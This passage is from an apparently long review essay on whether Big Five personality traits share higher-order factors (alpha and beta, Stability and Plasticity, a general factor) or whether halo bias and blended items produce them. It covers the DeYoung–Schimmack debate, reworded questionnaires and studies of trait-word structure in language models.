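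A general trait of good character would produce the same correlations as halo, so telling them apart requires evidence from outside the model. Anusic and colleagues analysed four datasets in which several informants had rated each person. Informants agreed moderately on alpha and beta, while halo was mostly unique to each informant. Bäckström, Björklund and colleagues (2020) describe a similar result for a questionnaire on competence at work in *Five-Factor Personality Inventories Have a Competence-Related Higher-Order Factor Due to Item Phrasing*. The general factors in self-ratings and peer ratings shared about 10% of their variance. That corresponds to a correlation of about .32, so roughly a third of what each informant's general factor measures is shared with the other. For the Big Five traits, the comparable figure was about half in the German data. A general factor is therefore not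 pure bias, but informants agree on it less than on ordinary traits.

The second piece of evidence is that halo correlated highly with a separate measure of bias. DeYoung describes this measure as what people's ratings of their own intelligence, attractiveness, athletic ability and knowledge of trivia had in common. There is little reason for good-looking people to know more trivia, so people who claim all four are probably overrating themselves. DeYoung found this result compelling, though he had many criticisms of the paper.

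A thesis from Estonia, *Halo-Alpha-Beta model to describe personality traits*, fitted the model to data from 355 students and concluded that halo sums up agreed positive traits and is not an evaluative bias. The low agreement between informants is hard to reconcile with that conclusion.

Halo can also occur when people don't flatter themselves on average. *Self–Other Agreement in Personality Reports*, a meta-analysis of 152 samples with 33,033 people, found that average self-ratings generally did not differ from average informant ratings. If half the people in a sample exaggerate their virtues and the other half understate theirs by as much, the averages will be accurate and all five traits will still correlate.

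### What DeYoung objected to

DeYoung thought the revised paper was excellent overall but doubted that the halo loadings should be equal. If halo is a tendency to give the desirable answer, it should affect more desirable traits more strongly, so equal loadings imply that the traits are equally desirable. He suggested letting the loadings vary and checking whether this improved the model's fit. Later he suggested setting each loading according to how desirable other people judge the trait to be, as Pettersson and colleagues had done in 2011.

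The existing correlations count against strict equality. In the 2010 meta-analysis of 144,117 people, the six correlations that should be identical run from .17 to .36, far too wide a range to be due to chance. In *The Properties and Utility of Less Evaluative Personality Scales*, Bäckström and Björklund (2020) had Swedish students rate the desirability of questionnaire items on a nine-point scale, and published averages for four narrower traits within each of the Big Five. Conscientiousness, Agreeableness and Emotional Stability averaged about 1.7 points from neutral, and Extraversion and Openness about 1.2 (assuming the published averages run from 0 to 8, which matches the overall means).

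If halo loadings are proportional to desirability, halo raises the correlations among the Stability traits most and the correlation between Extraversion and Openness least. In the Big Five Inventory sample, a halo that adds .14 to the six cross-metatrait correlations would add about .20 to those among the Stability traits and .10 to the one between Extraversion and Openness. Alpha would then have only .03 to .08 left to explain instead of .09 to .14, while beta would have .08 instead of .04. So we can't determine how strong alpha and beta are from one informant's ratings unless we know how desirable each trait is.

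Schimmack's later analyses partly address this. He let each item have its own halo loading and then calculated the loadings of the whole scales. For the IPIP-100, these were between .36 and .41 in absolute value for all five traits, so equal loadings are a good approximation for that questionnaire. The loadings also imply an average correlation of about .15 between the scales, compared with an observed .17, so halo explains nearly all of the average correlation there.

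DeYoung's second objection is that thinking badly of yourself is a real characteristic as well as a source of bias. Low self-worth is part of depression, which belongs to Neuroticism. If halo includes low self-worth, a model that removes halo also removes some true Neuroticism, and therefore weakens the correlations among traits that define alpha. He thinks this is probably why Anusic and colleagues sometimes had trouble finding alpha. Schimmack's explanation is that alpha comes from scales that mix the Big Five.

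Schimmack's own item loadings support DeYoung here. In the Big Five Inventory, the item about being depressed or blue loaded -.48 on halo and only .33 on Neuroticism, whereas the item about worrying loaded -.21 and .60. The item "full of energy" loaded .58 on halo and .34 on Extraversion. Lack of energy is a common symptom of depression, so halo in this model probably includes some real differences in mood.

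The 2009 paper also reported that halo was highly correlated with self-esteem, and concluded that halo is a bias in how people see themselves, not just in how they fill in questionnaires. DeYoung wasn't sure that the two biases can be separated. He wrote in his review that people don't deliberately match their rating of their own diligence to the rating they have just given their friendliness. He also doubted that the data could show whether high self-esteem causes favourable ratings or the reverse.

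Self-esteem scales are poor evidence in this dispute. Leising, Locke and colleagues (2016) measured self-enhancement by comparing people's judgments of themselves with judgments of and by others, using observed behaviour. The Rosenberg Self-Esteem Scale, a standard measure, reflected self-enhancement at least as strongly as scales designed to detect it. Part of the correlation between halo and self-esteem may therefore come from bias in both measures. But controlling for self-enhancement did not make people's ratings of their own intelligence more accurate, which suggests that bias is harder to remove than to measure.

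I think the two sides are closer here than their tone suggests.

Both accept that some people see themselves more favourably than others do, and that this affects their answers. They disagree about how much is lost by removing that effect. A man who wrongly believes that he is lazy, unkind and dull does have a low opinion of himself, but that opinion isn't evidence that he has those traits. The general factor, as Musek describes it, requires people to differ in the traits themselves, not only in their opinions of themselves.

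The third objection concerns fit. The halo-alpha-beta model is a bifactor model, in which a general factor and several narrower factors all influence the measures directly. DeYoung cites simulations by Greene and colleagues (2019) showing that such models often fit best even when a different model generated the data, because the general factor absorbs variance that belongs elsewhere. This is a good reason not to accept halo just because the model fits well, and it applies equally to a bifactor model of a general personality trait. It doesn't affect the evidence from the low agreement between informants or from the link with claims to be handsome and athletic.

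DeYoung suggested comparing the model with a simpler one that has no halo factor and lets alpha and beta correlate. He argued that the simpler model handles halo implicitly, because using both metatraits together to predict an outcome removes what they share. But the results can be misleading. Suppose halo contributes equally to both metatraits and makes them correlate .45, and an outcome depends only on the part of Stability that isn't halo. Plasticity is then unrelated to the outcome, but the estimated paths are about .93 for Stability and -.42 for Plasticity, because subtracting some of the Plasticity score helps to cancel the halo in the Stability score.

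Those numbers are very close to the .98 and -.48 that DeYoung and colleagues reported for students in the conformity study, where the metatraits also correlated .45. So halo alone could have produced Plasticity's negative path, if it had little effect on the answers about conformity.

### Claims of ability and claims of virtue

In 1998, Paulhus and John distinguished egoistic bias, the exaggeration of one's talents and status, from moralistic bias, the exaggeration of one's goodness and sense of duty. Anusic and colleagues called people with these biases superheroes and saints, respectively. The division resembles the one between the metatraits Plasticity and Stability. Claims to be bold and clever would raise Extraversion and Openness scores, and moral exaggeration would raise Agreeableness and Conscientiousness scores. If so, two biases could create two false metatraits, just as one bias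 can create a false general factor.

Neuroticism is the exception. DeYoung's review noted that, in Paulhus and John's analysis, bias in Neuroticism was more closely related to bias in Extraversion and Openness than to bias in Agreeableness and Conscientiousness. People who claim never to be rattled seem to be exaggerating their strength more than their virtue. This makes it harder to attribute Neuroticism's part in the conformity results to moral exaggeration. It may also help explain why Extraversion and Emotional Stability correlated more strongly in the German data when one informant rated both.

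*Alpha and Beta traits and egoistic and moralistic self-enhancement* (2013) tested the parallel on 416 Italian adults. They rated themselves on the Big Five, and both they and their acquaintances rated them on the two kinds of self-enhancement. The analysis separated the self-enhancement that different informants agreed on from the exaggeration found only in the self-ratings and from a halo common to all the self-ratings. Beta was related mainly to the egoistic kind and alpha mostly to the moralistic kind, even when only the agreed part was counted. But exaggeration and halo also explained a substantial part of both metatraits.

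The acquaintances did not rate the Big Five, so alpha and beta in this study still come from one informant each. Correcting such data for a single halo would still leave the two narrower biases in alpha and beta. Ratings by different informants avoid the problem, so the modest correlations remaining in the meta-analysis of multi-informant studies are better evidence for the metatraits than any corrected self-ratings.

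### Making the questions less flattering

Another approach is to reword the questions so that neither answer sounds much better than the other. Bäckström and Björklund did this with items from a standard pool. "Like order" became "Am only pleased if things are put in systematic order", and "Avoid contact with others" became "Feel at ease even with being alone". The items' average desirability fell from 6.55 to 5.67 on a nine-point scale where 5 is neutral. Among the original items, the more desirable an item was, the more strongly it correlated with a measure of evaluative responding (r = .72), but this relation almost disappeared after rewording (r = .09).

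They then compared the fit of several models to each questionnaire. The table shows the fit index that runs from 0 to 1. The first model has five uncorrelated traits, the second adds a general factor, and the third replaces the general factor with alpha and beta. The GFM-100 is a set of 100 Big Five items, which Bäckström and Björklund split into the 50 with the highest average ratings (the most evaluative) and the 50 with the lowest.

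| Questionnaire | People | Five uncorrelated traits | General factor | Alpha and beta |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reworded items, English | 737 | .862 | .875 | .875 |
| Reworded items, Swedish | 705 | .844 | .850 | .855 |
| GFM-100, least evaluative half | 6,044 | .852 | .914 | .884 |
| GFM-100, most evaluative half | 6,044 | .817 | .942 | .942 |
| BFI-2 (a revised Big Five Inventory) | 249 | .722 | .835 | .839 |
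| IPIP-300, Swedish | 1,266 | .564 | .682 | .682 |

A general factor improved the fit by .11 to .13 for the three most evaluative questionnaires, by .06 for the less evaluative half of the GFM-100, and by about .01 for the reworded items. Bäckström and Björklund had set .02 as the smallest improvement that mattered. The two halves of the GFM-100 make an especially useful comparison because the same 6,044 people answered both. In another experiment they describe, rewording the items to be neutral made the evaluative factor disappear, and rewording them to be evaluative brought it back. This is strong evidence that wording produces much of the general factor in self-ratings.

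The two-factor model, with alpha and beta, hardly ever fitted better than a general factor, and only the NEO-PI-R gave it some weak support. It should never fit worse, because a general factor is the same as alpha and beta with a correlation of exactly 1. (It does once in the table, probably because of the estimation problems that Bäckström and Björklund mention.) The lack of support isn't surprising in the standard questionnaires, because a strong halo makes the two metatraits look like one. The reworded items are more of a problem for DeYoung, because if halo had been hiding two real metatraits, removing it should have made them easier to see.

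Rewording may have removed some of the trait content along with the flattery. Someone who is pleased *only* when things are in order sounds rigid, and a rigid person may be less agreeable than a merely tidy one. The reworded Conscientiousness and Emotional Stability scales lost little, correlating .82 and .88 with the same traits on the BFI-2, but Extraversion correlated only .45 and Agreeableness .67. Beta depends on Extraversion, so its absence from the reworded English items is weaker evidence than alpha's absence. Correlations between traits of the size found across informants would also add little to an index that mostly reflects the strong correlations within each trait.

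The reworded items are also relevant to DeYoung's point about self-worth. Even with neutral wording, Emotional Stability correlated .66 with self-esteem in the English-speaking sample and .76 in the Swedish one. It also correlated with all five scales of the evaluative questionnaires, including .43 with Conscientiousness and .48 with Extraversion on the GFM-100. Bäckström and Björklund concluded that Emotional Stability captures part of the evaluative factor, so removing that factor entirely would probably remove some real variation in calmness.

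### Items about doing things well

Bäckström and colleagues suspected that wording about competence matters more than other wording. Some items describe how often people do something or how much they like it, such as "Love large parties". Others describe how well they do it, such as "Is efficient, gets things done". Thirty students per questionnaire sorted the items and classed about half as describing competence. The researchers, who served as the four experts, put the share at about a third.

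When the researchers analysed the competence items separately from the other items, the competence items had a stronger first factor in all three questionnaires. Using the experts' sorting, it explained 28% of the variance against 17% for the other items in the NEO-PI-R, 26% against 20% in the IPIP-300, and 34% against 25% in the BFI-2. But the competence items came disproportionately from Conscientiousness and Neuroticism, which confounded the comparison. So the researchers wrote a new questionnaire that paired every competence item with an item on the same subject that wasn't about competence. In 200 students, the first factor of the five scales explained 45% of the variance for the competence items and 37% for the items paired with them.

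The difference is real but modest, and the general factors of the two sets correlated so highly that the software could not separate them. In this experiment, competence wording strengthened a general factor that was already there, although the paper's title says that wording causes the factor. Bäckström and colleagues suggest that competence items prompt some people to evaluate themselves, which would be another form of halo. The students' sorting fits this idea, because 84% of them counted "Feel sympathy for those who are worse off than myself" as a sign of competence. They may have been sorting items by how good they sounded.

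Advocates of the general factor interpret it as social effectiveness, so they could reply that it is competence. In a final study of 201 people, the general factor of the Big Five correlated .84 with a general factor of self-rated competence at work, although the combined model fitted badly. But both ratings came from the same person, so halo would also produce this correlation. A fairer test would be whether colleagues rate people who score high on the general factor as better at their jobs, and whether the factor predicts those ratings beyond Conscientiousness and Emotional Stability.

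## Do items that mix two traits produce the two factors?

Like halo, items that blend two traits can make unrelated traits look correlated, as Ashton, Lee, Goldberg and de Vries argued in *Higher-order factors of personality* (2009). "Adventurous", for example, reflects both Extraversion and Openness. Psychologists call an item's loading on a trait other than its own a cross-loading.

### Two models with the same scale correlation

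Suppose an Extraversion scale consists of "talkative", "outgoing" and "adventurous", an Openness scale consists of "curious", "imaginative" and "artistic", and each item loads .6 on its own trait. In the blend model, the two traits are uncorrelated, but "adventurous" also loads .6 on Openness. In the metatrait model, each item loads only on its own trait, but the traits correlate .33, as they would if each loaded .58 on Plasticity.

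| Correlation | Blend model | Metatrait model |
|---|---|---|
| "Talkative" with each Openness item | 0 | .12 |
| "Outgoing" with each Openness item | 0 | .12 |
| "Adventurous" with each Openness item | .36 | .12 |
| Extraversion total with Openness total | .21 | .21 |

The nine correlations between an Extraversion item and an Openness item add up to 1.08 in both models, and the correlation between the totals depends only on that sum. A researcher who has only the totals therefore can't tell the models apart, however many people fill in the questionnaire. The item scores make it easy, because without "adventurous" the correlation between the totals falls to zero under the blend model but only to .19 under the metatrait model.

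Real questionnaires are harder to interpret because many items may have small cross-loadings. If every Extraversion item loaded .57 on Extraversion and .2 on Openness, and the traits were unrelated, the item correlations would match the metatrait model exactly. The metatrait model would describe the same data more simply, with one correlation in place of three cross-loadings. Many small cross-loadings in the same direction are therefore the sign of a metatrait at the item level.

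In 2019 Schimmack looked for this pattern in two questionnaires and found little of it for Plasticity. In the Big Five Inventory, two of the eight Extraversion items loaded on Openness. The only Openness item that loaded on Extraversion, about liking to reflect, did so negatively. The IPIP-100 had one such item in each direction, and again the Openness item loaded negatively. But if the two traits really correlated at .2, an item that loads .6 on its own trait would load only .12 on the other. Schimmack's models set most cross-loadings to zero, and he conceded that this might hide some relationships.

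### What Ashton and colleagues compared

To test the two accounts, Ashton and colleagues needed measures narrower than the Big Five, so they used DeYoung and colleagues' Big Five Aspect Scales. These divide each trait into two aspects, which gives ten scales with 45 correlations between them. In three samples, a model with unrelated traits and some cross-loadings fitted better than a model with metatraits and no cross-loadings.

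DeYoung set out his objections in a letter to Jack Block, a prominent critic of the Big Five, and later posted them on Schimmack's blog. He first criticised how Ashton and colleagues had chosen the cross-loadings. They used modification indices, which estimate how much a model's fit would improve if a loading set to zero were free to vary, and freed the five loadings with the largest indices. DeYoung pointed out that these are, by definition, the five that most improve the fit in that sample, so the fit was bound to improve. Richardson, Bates and colleagues (2025), in *Are Higher-Order Constructs in Evolutionary Psychology Attributable to Omitted Cross-Loading Bias?*, agree that the method tends to fit models too closely to one sample, although they are sympathetic to Ashton's conclusion.

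His other objection was about which traits the cross-loadings linked. Three of the five linked a Stability trait to a Plasticity trait. Such links can explain why Extraversion correlates with Neuroticism, for example, but the metatraits are based on the correlations within each group. No other trait's scales loaded on Neuroticism, and Neuroticism's own two scales had only one cross-loading, on Extraversion. The cross-loadings therefore left Neuroticism's correlations with Agreeableness and Conscientiousness unexplained, and those are two of the three correlations that define Stability.

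This is a good objection to blends as an explanation of Stability, but it doesn't vindicate the metatrait model that fit worse. DeYoung accepts that most traits mix more than one of the Big Five, and says that a metatrait model without cross-loadings was bound to fit poorly. The comparison was between a model with blends but no metatraits and one with metatraits but no blends. If both exist, the model that left out the smaller effect would have fit better.

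Ashton and colleagues also found uncorrelated markers for all six traits of the HEXACO, a rival to the Big Five. This shows that a questionnaire can measure broad traits with uncorrelated scales, but the traits themselves could still be correlated, because researchers can often find narrow parts of two related traits that happen to be unrelated. DeYoung also says that the HEXACO questionnaire's developers deliberately kept the correlations between its domains low.

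### Which pairs of traits do questionnaires blend?

Blends can produce the two factors only if they mostly mix traits from the same metatrait and join the desirable end of one trait to the desirable end of the other. Ashton and colleagues argued, according to DeYoung, that such blends are more common than those joining a desirable end to an undesirable one, especially among the Stability traits. He replied that many words, such as "sensitive" and "sentimental", describe people who are both anxious and kind. There are enough of these words to define Emotionality, one of the six HEXACO factors. They would make Agreeableness and Emotional Stability correlate negatively, whereas the Stability factor requires a positive correlation.

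*A facet atlas* allows a rough count. *A facet atlas* analysed 268 narrow scales from many personality questionnaires and found that 157 of them loaded above .25, in absolute value, on more than one of the Big Five. Of these, 135 blended exactly two traits:

| Within a metatrait | Scales | Across metatraits | Scales |
|---|---|---|---|
| A and N | 35 | E and A | 22 |
| C and N | 13 | C and O | 15 |
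| E and O | 5 | E and N | 12 |
| A and C | 4 | A and O | 11 |
| | | E and C | 10 |
| | | N and O | 8 |

Of the 135 blends, 57 (42%) mix two traits from the same metatrait. An even spread would give 40%, because four of the ten possible trait pairs lie within a metatrait. So blends are not concentrated in the pairs where they could imitate the metatraits.

The number of blended scales differs greatly between pairs of traits, though. Agreeableness and Neuroticism share the most, so blended scales could easily distort their correlation, although some of these blends raise it and others lower it. Extraversion and Openness share only five scales, and Agreeableness and Conscientiousness only four. A few blends can still matter if a questionnaire relies on them, as the argument over Plasticity shows.

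### Three hundred and ninety-five adjectives

DeYoung's main reply was a new analysis, posted in the same exchange. He used ratings by 700 people in a community sample from Eugene and Springfield, Oregon, on 395 adjectives commonly used to describe people. He left out words that were purely evaluative ("awful"), physical, demographic, or about circumstances ("lucky"). He then extracted five factors, allowing every adjective to load on every factor and the factors to correlate.

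The four correlations that the metatraits predict were .26 between Conscientiousness and Emotional Stability (reversed Neuroticism), .24 between Extraversion and Openness, .23 between Agreeableness and Emotional Stability, and .21 between Agreeableness and Conscientiousness. The other six ranged from -.09 to .14 and averaged about .04. When DeYoung factor-analyzed the five factors, he again obtained Stability and Plasticity, which correlated only .05. Openness fit the pattern least cleanly, loading .60 on Plasticity and .25 on Stability.

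The obvious weakness is that each person was rated by a single informant, which DeYoung admits can let halo distort the results. Halo should raise all ten correlations between the traits, and Extraversion was slightly negatively related to Emotional Stability. That doesn't rule halo out, because in this analysis it may have affected the factors themselves. The adjectives "selfish", "greedy", "rude" and "cruel" describe low Agreeableness, yet each loaded more strongly on the Neuroticism factor (.48 to .54) than on Agreeableness (-.24 to -.36). "Cheerful" and "joyful", usually signs of Extraversion, loaded mainly on Agreeableness. The Neuroticism factor was therefore partly a factor of unflattering words and the Agreeableness factor partly one of flattering words, so the correlation between them may not reflect a link between anxiety and kindness.

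Rotation is a less obvious problem. Allowing every cross-loading doesn't determine how strongly the factors correlate, because the program still has to set the angle between the axes. DeYoung used a rule called oblimin, which looks for axes that leave few items with sizeable loadings on both. Blended items lie between the axes and pull them toward each other. In the blend model above, the traits are unrelated and "adventurous" is the only blended item, but oblimin still produces two factors that correlate about .29. If the program first rescales the items so that each counts equally, as many do by default, the correlation is about .13. DeYoung's adjectives include several blends, such as "powerful" and "bold", which both loaded about .5 on Extraversion and almost as strongly on Openness.

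DeYoung is right that his method accounts for every possible cross-loading, but he is too confident about the correlations. Still, items that mix two traits don't easily explain why the four largest of the ten correlations were exactly the four that his theory required. The analysis never went through peer review. In the list he posted, the loadings for "insensitive" and "inspirational" seem to have been swapped, which a reviewer might have caught, though it doesn't affect the conclusion.

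*The Big Five and Big Two personality factors in Mongolia* (2022) used a similar procedure on a much shorter, 15-item questionnaire. It also found a Plasticity component and a Stability component, which explained 24.9% and 23.5% of the variance in the five traits. If the traits were uncorrelated, each component would explain 20%, so the correlations behind the two components must have been small. In a stricter confirmatory model, the metatraits were recognisable but less clear than in Western countries.

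### The dispute over novelty seeking

In 2020 Schimmack and DeYoung argued over Plasticity again on Replication Index, using analyses that were not peer-reviewed. Neither man was neutral. DeYoung was defending his own theory, and Schimmack disclosed that he had included a Plasticity factor in the 2009 halo-alpha-beta model mainly because of pressure from DeYoung as a reviewer, that he had never really believed in it, and that he was very pleased with his new results.

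Schimmack used public data that David Condon and William Revelle had collected online from tens of thousands of people, each of whom answered a subset of more than 600 items. He drew on two questionnaires' lists of facets to assemble seven facets of Extraversion, such as sociability, boldness and liveliness, and eight of Openness, such as imagination, fantasy and novelty seeking. If Plasticity raises both traits, facets of one should generally correlate positively with facets of the other.

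Of the 56 correlations between an Extraversion facet and an Openness facet, 24 were above .10 and 12 were below -.10. Novelty seeking, an Openness facet, correlated strongly and positively with all seven Extraversion facets. Without it, 17 of the remaining 49 correlations were above .10 and 12 were below -.10, so they leaned only slightly positive. Fantasy and progressive attitudes tended to correlate negatively with Extraversion.

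Schimmack then fitted a model with an Extraversion factor and an Openness factor above the facets. A simple version did not fit, so he added cross-loadings and direct links between particular facets until the model fit nearly as well as one in which all the facets could correlate freely. In the final model, novelty seeking loaded on both traits, more strongly on Extraversion, and the correlation between Extraversion and Openness was slightly negative but close to zero.

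DeYoung reanalyzed Schimmack's published correlations using exploratory factor analysis with oblimin rotation. Extraversion and Openness now correlated .27, which would give each a loading of about .5 on Plasticity. He thought Schimmack's added cross-loadings and links had removed the correlation Schimmack was looking for.

The difference comes mainly from how each analysis treats facets that lie between the two traits. In DeYoung's solution, novelty seeking correlated .63 with the Extraversion factor and .50 with the Openness factor, so it pulled the axes together, as "adventurous" does in the example. Sociability, one of the purest Extraversion facets, correlated .88 with Extraversion. If it were related to Openness only through Extraversion, it should correlate .88 × .27, or about .23, with Openness, but the actual correlation was -.04. For boldness, another of the purest facets, the expected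 correlation was .24 and the actual one was .08. Estimating the correlation between the traits from all the facets except novelty seeking gives roughly .14 to .19, which is between Schimmack's estimate and DeYoung's. Neither analysis removed halo, which could account for much of the remaining correlation.

The estimated correlation between Extraversion and Openness can depend heavily on which facets are allowed to load on both traits. Schimmack (2019), in *Testing Hierarchical Models of Personality with Confirmatory Factor Analysis*, fitted two models to the same 808 people's answers to a web questionnaire. In the first, every Openness facet could load on Extraversion and every Extraversion facet on Openness. Excitement seeking then loaded partly on Openness, openness to activities loaded partly on Extraversion, and the two traits correlated .08. In the second, he set those two cross-loadings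 to zero, and the correlation rose to .70. The models fitted equally well, both with a fit index of .779.

The same happens in the example with six adjectives. If a researcher treats "adventurous" as a pure measure of Extraversion, the Extraversion axis has to run through it. This puts the axis halfway towards Openness and produces a correlation of .71 between the two factors. "Talkative" and "outgoing" then need cross-loadings of -.6 on Openness to cancel the correlation with Openness that the new axis would otherwise imply. The item correlations stay the same, but the meaning of "Extraversion" changes from sociability to something closer to a taste for adventure.

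The .08 also had a standard error of .17, so it was compatible with DeYoung's .27. Fit alone can't settle the dispute, because researchers first need to agree on which facets define each trait. DeYoung said he would give up Plasticity if what good indicators of Extraversion share did not correlate positively with what good indicators of Openness share. Schimmack asked for a list of those indicators, and the exchange ended there. A list fixed in advance would make a fair test possible, and Schimmack had set aside part of Condon and Revelle's data for checking results on new people.

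DeYoung and Schimmack also disagree about novelty seeking, which DeYoung sees as a direct indicator of Plasticity. Schimmack thinks it is an ordinary facet influenced by both Extraversion and Openness, and that the theory's claims about exploration, dopamine and delinquency should apply to it instead of to Plasticity. If DeYoung is right, facets of Extraversion should correlate with facets of Openness even without novelty seeking, but in these data they do so only weakly. DeYoung replied that influences specific to some facets, such as fantasy, may cancel out the effect of Plasticity. That could be true, but a theory is hard to test if it can attribute every negative correlation to something else.

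### Anger, worry and Stability

Stability has a similar problem with Neuroticism. In the 2019 analysis, Schimmack used 179 items to measure the facets and averaged the correlations between facets of different traits. He then repeated this with a factor that removed halo from each item. The table shows the four pairs of traits that define the metatraits and one that doesn't, next to DeYoung's results for adjectives, with Neuroticism reversed.

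| Pair of traits | Adjectives, between factors | Facets, average | Facets, halo removed |
|---|---|---|---|
| E and O | .24 | .16 | .07 |
| C and Emotional Stability | .26 | .21 | .07 |
| A and Emotional Stability | .23 | .15 | .06 |
| A and C | .21 | .15 | .01 |
| E and Emotional Stability | -.09 | .14 | .05 |

Schimmack concluded that the data contain no evidence for alpha and beta. The near-zero correlation between Agreeableness and Conscientiousness counts against Stability, which should make them correlate. But the other figures understate the correlations between traits, because each facet measures its trait imperfectly. If facets load about .6 on their traits, an average correlation of .07 between facets corresponds to about .19 between the traits, which is not far from DeYoung's .24 for Extraversion and Openness. A stronger point in Schimmack's favour is that Extraversion and Emotional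 Stability correlate almost as highly, though they should be nearly unrelated.

The averages also combine facets that correlate with other traits in opposite directions. After Schimmack removed halo, anger was clearly associated with low Agreeableness and correlated -.30 with deliberation, a facet of Conscientiousness. Anxiety instead correlated .20 with morality and .22 with self-discipline, and Schimmack suggests that it may help to keep people from behaving badly. As with the word lists in different languages, the strength of the Stability factor in a questionnaire will therefore depend on whether more of its items are about temper or about worry. *A facet atlas* fits this, since one of its examples of a blend of Agreeableness and Neuroticism is the Volatility scale, the irritable half of Neuroticism in the Big Five Aspect Scales.

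### Allowing every cross-loading

Exploratory structural equation modelling lets every item or facet load on every factor, as exploratory factor analysis does, so researchers don't have to guess which cross-loadings exist. It also gives standard errors and measures of model fit, as confirmatory factor analysis does.

Richardson and colleagues explain why items that load on two traits matter for higher-order factors. An ordinary confirmatory model that omits a cross-loading still has to reproduce the correlations it caused, and usually can do so only by raising the correlations between the factors. Even omitted cross-loadings of about .10 can have this effect, which makes it look as if there were a higher-order factor above the traits. Simple total scores are less vulnerable because cross-loadings in opposite directions partly cancel when the items are added up.

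Furnham, Guenole and colleagues (2012), in *The NEO Personality Inventory-Revised*, applied the method to 4,937 British adults, mostly middle and senior managers, who had taken the NEO PI-R when applying for a job or a promotion. The fit index was about .65 when each of the 30 facets could load only on its assigned trait, and .91 when all cross-loadings were allowed. Some facets loaded more strongly on other traits than on their own. Among men, the assertiveness facet loaded .32 on Extraversion, its assigned trait, and -.42 on Agreeableness, and the impulsiveness facet of Neuroticism loaded more strongly on Extraversion and low Conscientiousness than on Neuroticism.

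Furnham and colleagues then looked for factors above the five by estimating each person's score on the five traits and analysing those scores. With scores from the restricted model, they found two factors that resembled Plasticity and Stability, which they call "alpha" and "beta", the reverse of Digman's usage. Extraversion and Openness loaded .77 and .87 on the first, and Neuroticism and Conscientiousness loaded -.83 and .80 on the second, but Agreeableness loaded only about .2 on either. With scores from the better model, the two-factor analysis gave no usable solution, and a single general factor converged but fitted very badly. They concluded that this questionnaire does not support any factors above the five.

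The rejection of alpha and beta is less secure than the abstract suggests. With only five scores, a two-factor exploratory model has one degree of freedom, and one of its factors rests on two traits. Such models often fail even when they are correct, so the failure is weak evidence against the factors. Job applicants also have a strong reason to present themselves well, which may have changed the correlations. The correlations between the five traits are more informative. The better model allowed for items that mix two traits, so such items can't explain why Neuroticism still correlated -.45 with Conscientiousness. But Agreeableness and Conscientiousness correlated only -.06.

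Richardson and colleagues analyzed adjective self-ratings from 1,791 American adults in a national telephone sample and found 35 cross-loadings above .10, 14 of them above .20. The fit index rose from .845 for the restricted model to .969 when all cross-loadings were free. All ten correlations between the traits were larger in the restricted model, and two were at least twice as large. Agreeableness and Neuroticism correlated in the restricted model and in the simple totals, but were almost unrelated once the cross-loadings were free.

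They were testing the general factor of personality, and their results count against it. Three of Neuroticism's four correlations with the other traits were trivial. Adding a general factor to the model improved the fit slightly, but three of the four Neuroticism items loaded below .20 on it. They concluded that the general factor is probably an artifact of omitted cross-loadings. A general factor did survive when they applied the same method to a questionnaire on emotional intelligence, so the method doesn't always rule one out.

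Richardson and colleagues did not test Stability and Plasticity, but a Stability factor requires Neuroticism to correlate with both Agreeableness and Conscientiousness, and in their data it was unrelated to Agreeableness. Among the British managers, Agreeableness was instead unrelated to Conscientiousness. Agreeableness fits Stability worst in both samples, although it was the strongest indicator of Stability when several informants rated the German and Turkish students. Its scores also changed most when Furnham and colleagues allowed cross-loadings, correlating only .80 between their two models, compared with .92 or more for the other four traits. How Agreeableness relates to Neuroticism and Conscientiousness seems to depend a good deal on which items are used to measure it.

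## Trait words and questionnaire answers in language models

Language models learn to predict text from very large collections of it, much of which describes people. Researchers have looked for personality structure in them in two ways. Some measure which trait words a model treats as similar, for example whether it groups "kind" with "reliable". Others give the model a personality questionnaire and score its answers as they would a person's. Neither method measures behaviour, such as the broad misbehaviour that training on a narrow set of bad examples can cause.

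### Which trait words go together

Cutler and Condon (2022), in *Deep Lexical Hypothesis*, used Microsoft's language model DeBERTa to analyze 435 personality adjectives. They placed each adjective in the sentence "Those close to me say I have a ... personality", next to two blanks. The model represents what might fill a blank as a list of 1,024 numbers, so two adjectives get similar lists if the model predicts similar words beside them. Cutler and Condon correlated the adjectives across these numbers, instead of across people as in an ordinary study, and then extracted components as usual.

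Cutler and Condon compared the language-model components with those from 899 self-ratings and peer ratings on the same adjectives. The first three unrotated components had congruence coefficients of .89, .79 and .79 with their counterparts from the ratings. Cutler and Condon treated .85 as the minimum for fair similarity, so only the first component met their standard. They named the three components Affiliation, Dynamism and Order, and noted that these overlap with alpha and beta and with Stability and Plasticity.

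The components found in language models overlap only loosely with Stability and Plasticity. Stability should include Conscientiousness, but the words for that trait mostly formed a separate component, Order. Plasticity should include Openness/Intellect, but in all 18 models that Cutler and Condon tried, Intellect and Neuroticism both matched the first component best, and neither formed a component of its own.

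The first component may also reflect praise more than Agreeableness, since "intelligent" loaded .77 on it, almost as high as "generous" (.80) and "kind" (.78). The second component contrasts "impetuous" and "excitable" with "sedate" and "reserved", and neither end is clearly better. So in this study the first dimension is close to good versus bad, the second is lively versus restrained, and the full Big Five never appear. In a model trained to detect toxic online comments, the adjectives fell along a single dimension.

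Suh, Moon and colleagues (2024), in *Rediscovering the Latent Dimensions of Personality with Large Language Models*, reached a different result with a different method. They showed models 208 personal stories and asked for one adjective describing each story's author. For each of 100 adjectives, they recorded the probability the model assigned to it as the answer. Five components explained 74.3% of the variance in these probabilities, which they matched, in order, to Extraversion, Openness, Agreeableness, Neuroticism and Conscientiousness.

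The table shows some of the words with the most extreme loadings on the first three components in each study. In the DeBERTa study, the top words for the first component were all at the same end.

| Component | DeBERTa, adjectives in a sentence | Adjectives for a story's author |
|---|---|---|
| First | amiable, sincere, generous, intelligent | careless, energetic, disorganized against introspective, quiet, reserved |
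| Second | impetuous, excitable, zealous against sedate, restrained, reserved | anxious, introverted, withdrawn against daring, energetic, creative |
| Third | exacting, strict, decisive against lax, gullible, naive | kind, helpful, generous, steady against rude, distrustful, complex |

The first component from the stories groups "energetic" with "careless", so it is not a good-bad factor. Judging by the words alone, the second component somewhat resembles reversed Plasticity, and the third resembles Stability, with "organized" and "neat" near the same end as kindness. But unrotated components can blend unrelated traits. The third component correctly predicted whether the author was agreeable for 82% of the stories, but whether the author was conscientious for only 60%. Guessing would be right about 50% of the time.

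The study can't show which factors lie above the Big Five, because GPT-4, rather than people, wrote the stories from assigned profiles. It wrote ten stories for each of the 32 combinations of high and low scores on the five traits, and 208 remained after the removal of those that used trait words openly. The traits were therefore nearly independent by design. The result shows that models can recover five differences written into the text, which is impressive but doesn't tell us how traits go together in people.

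### One desirable block, two blocks or neither

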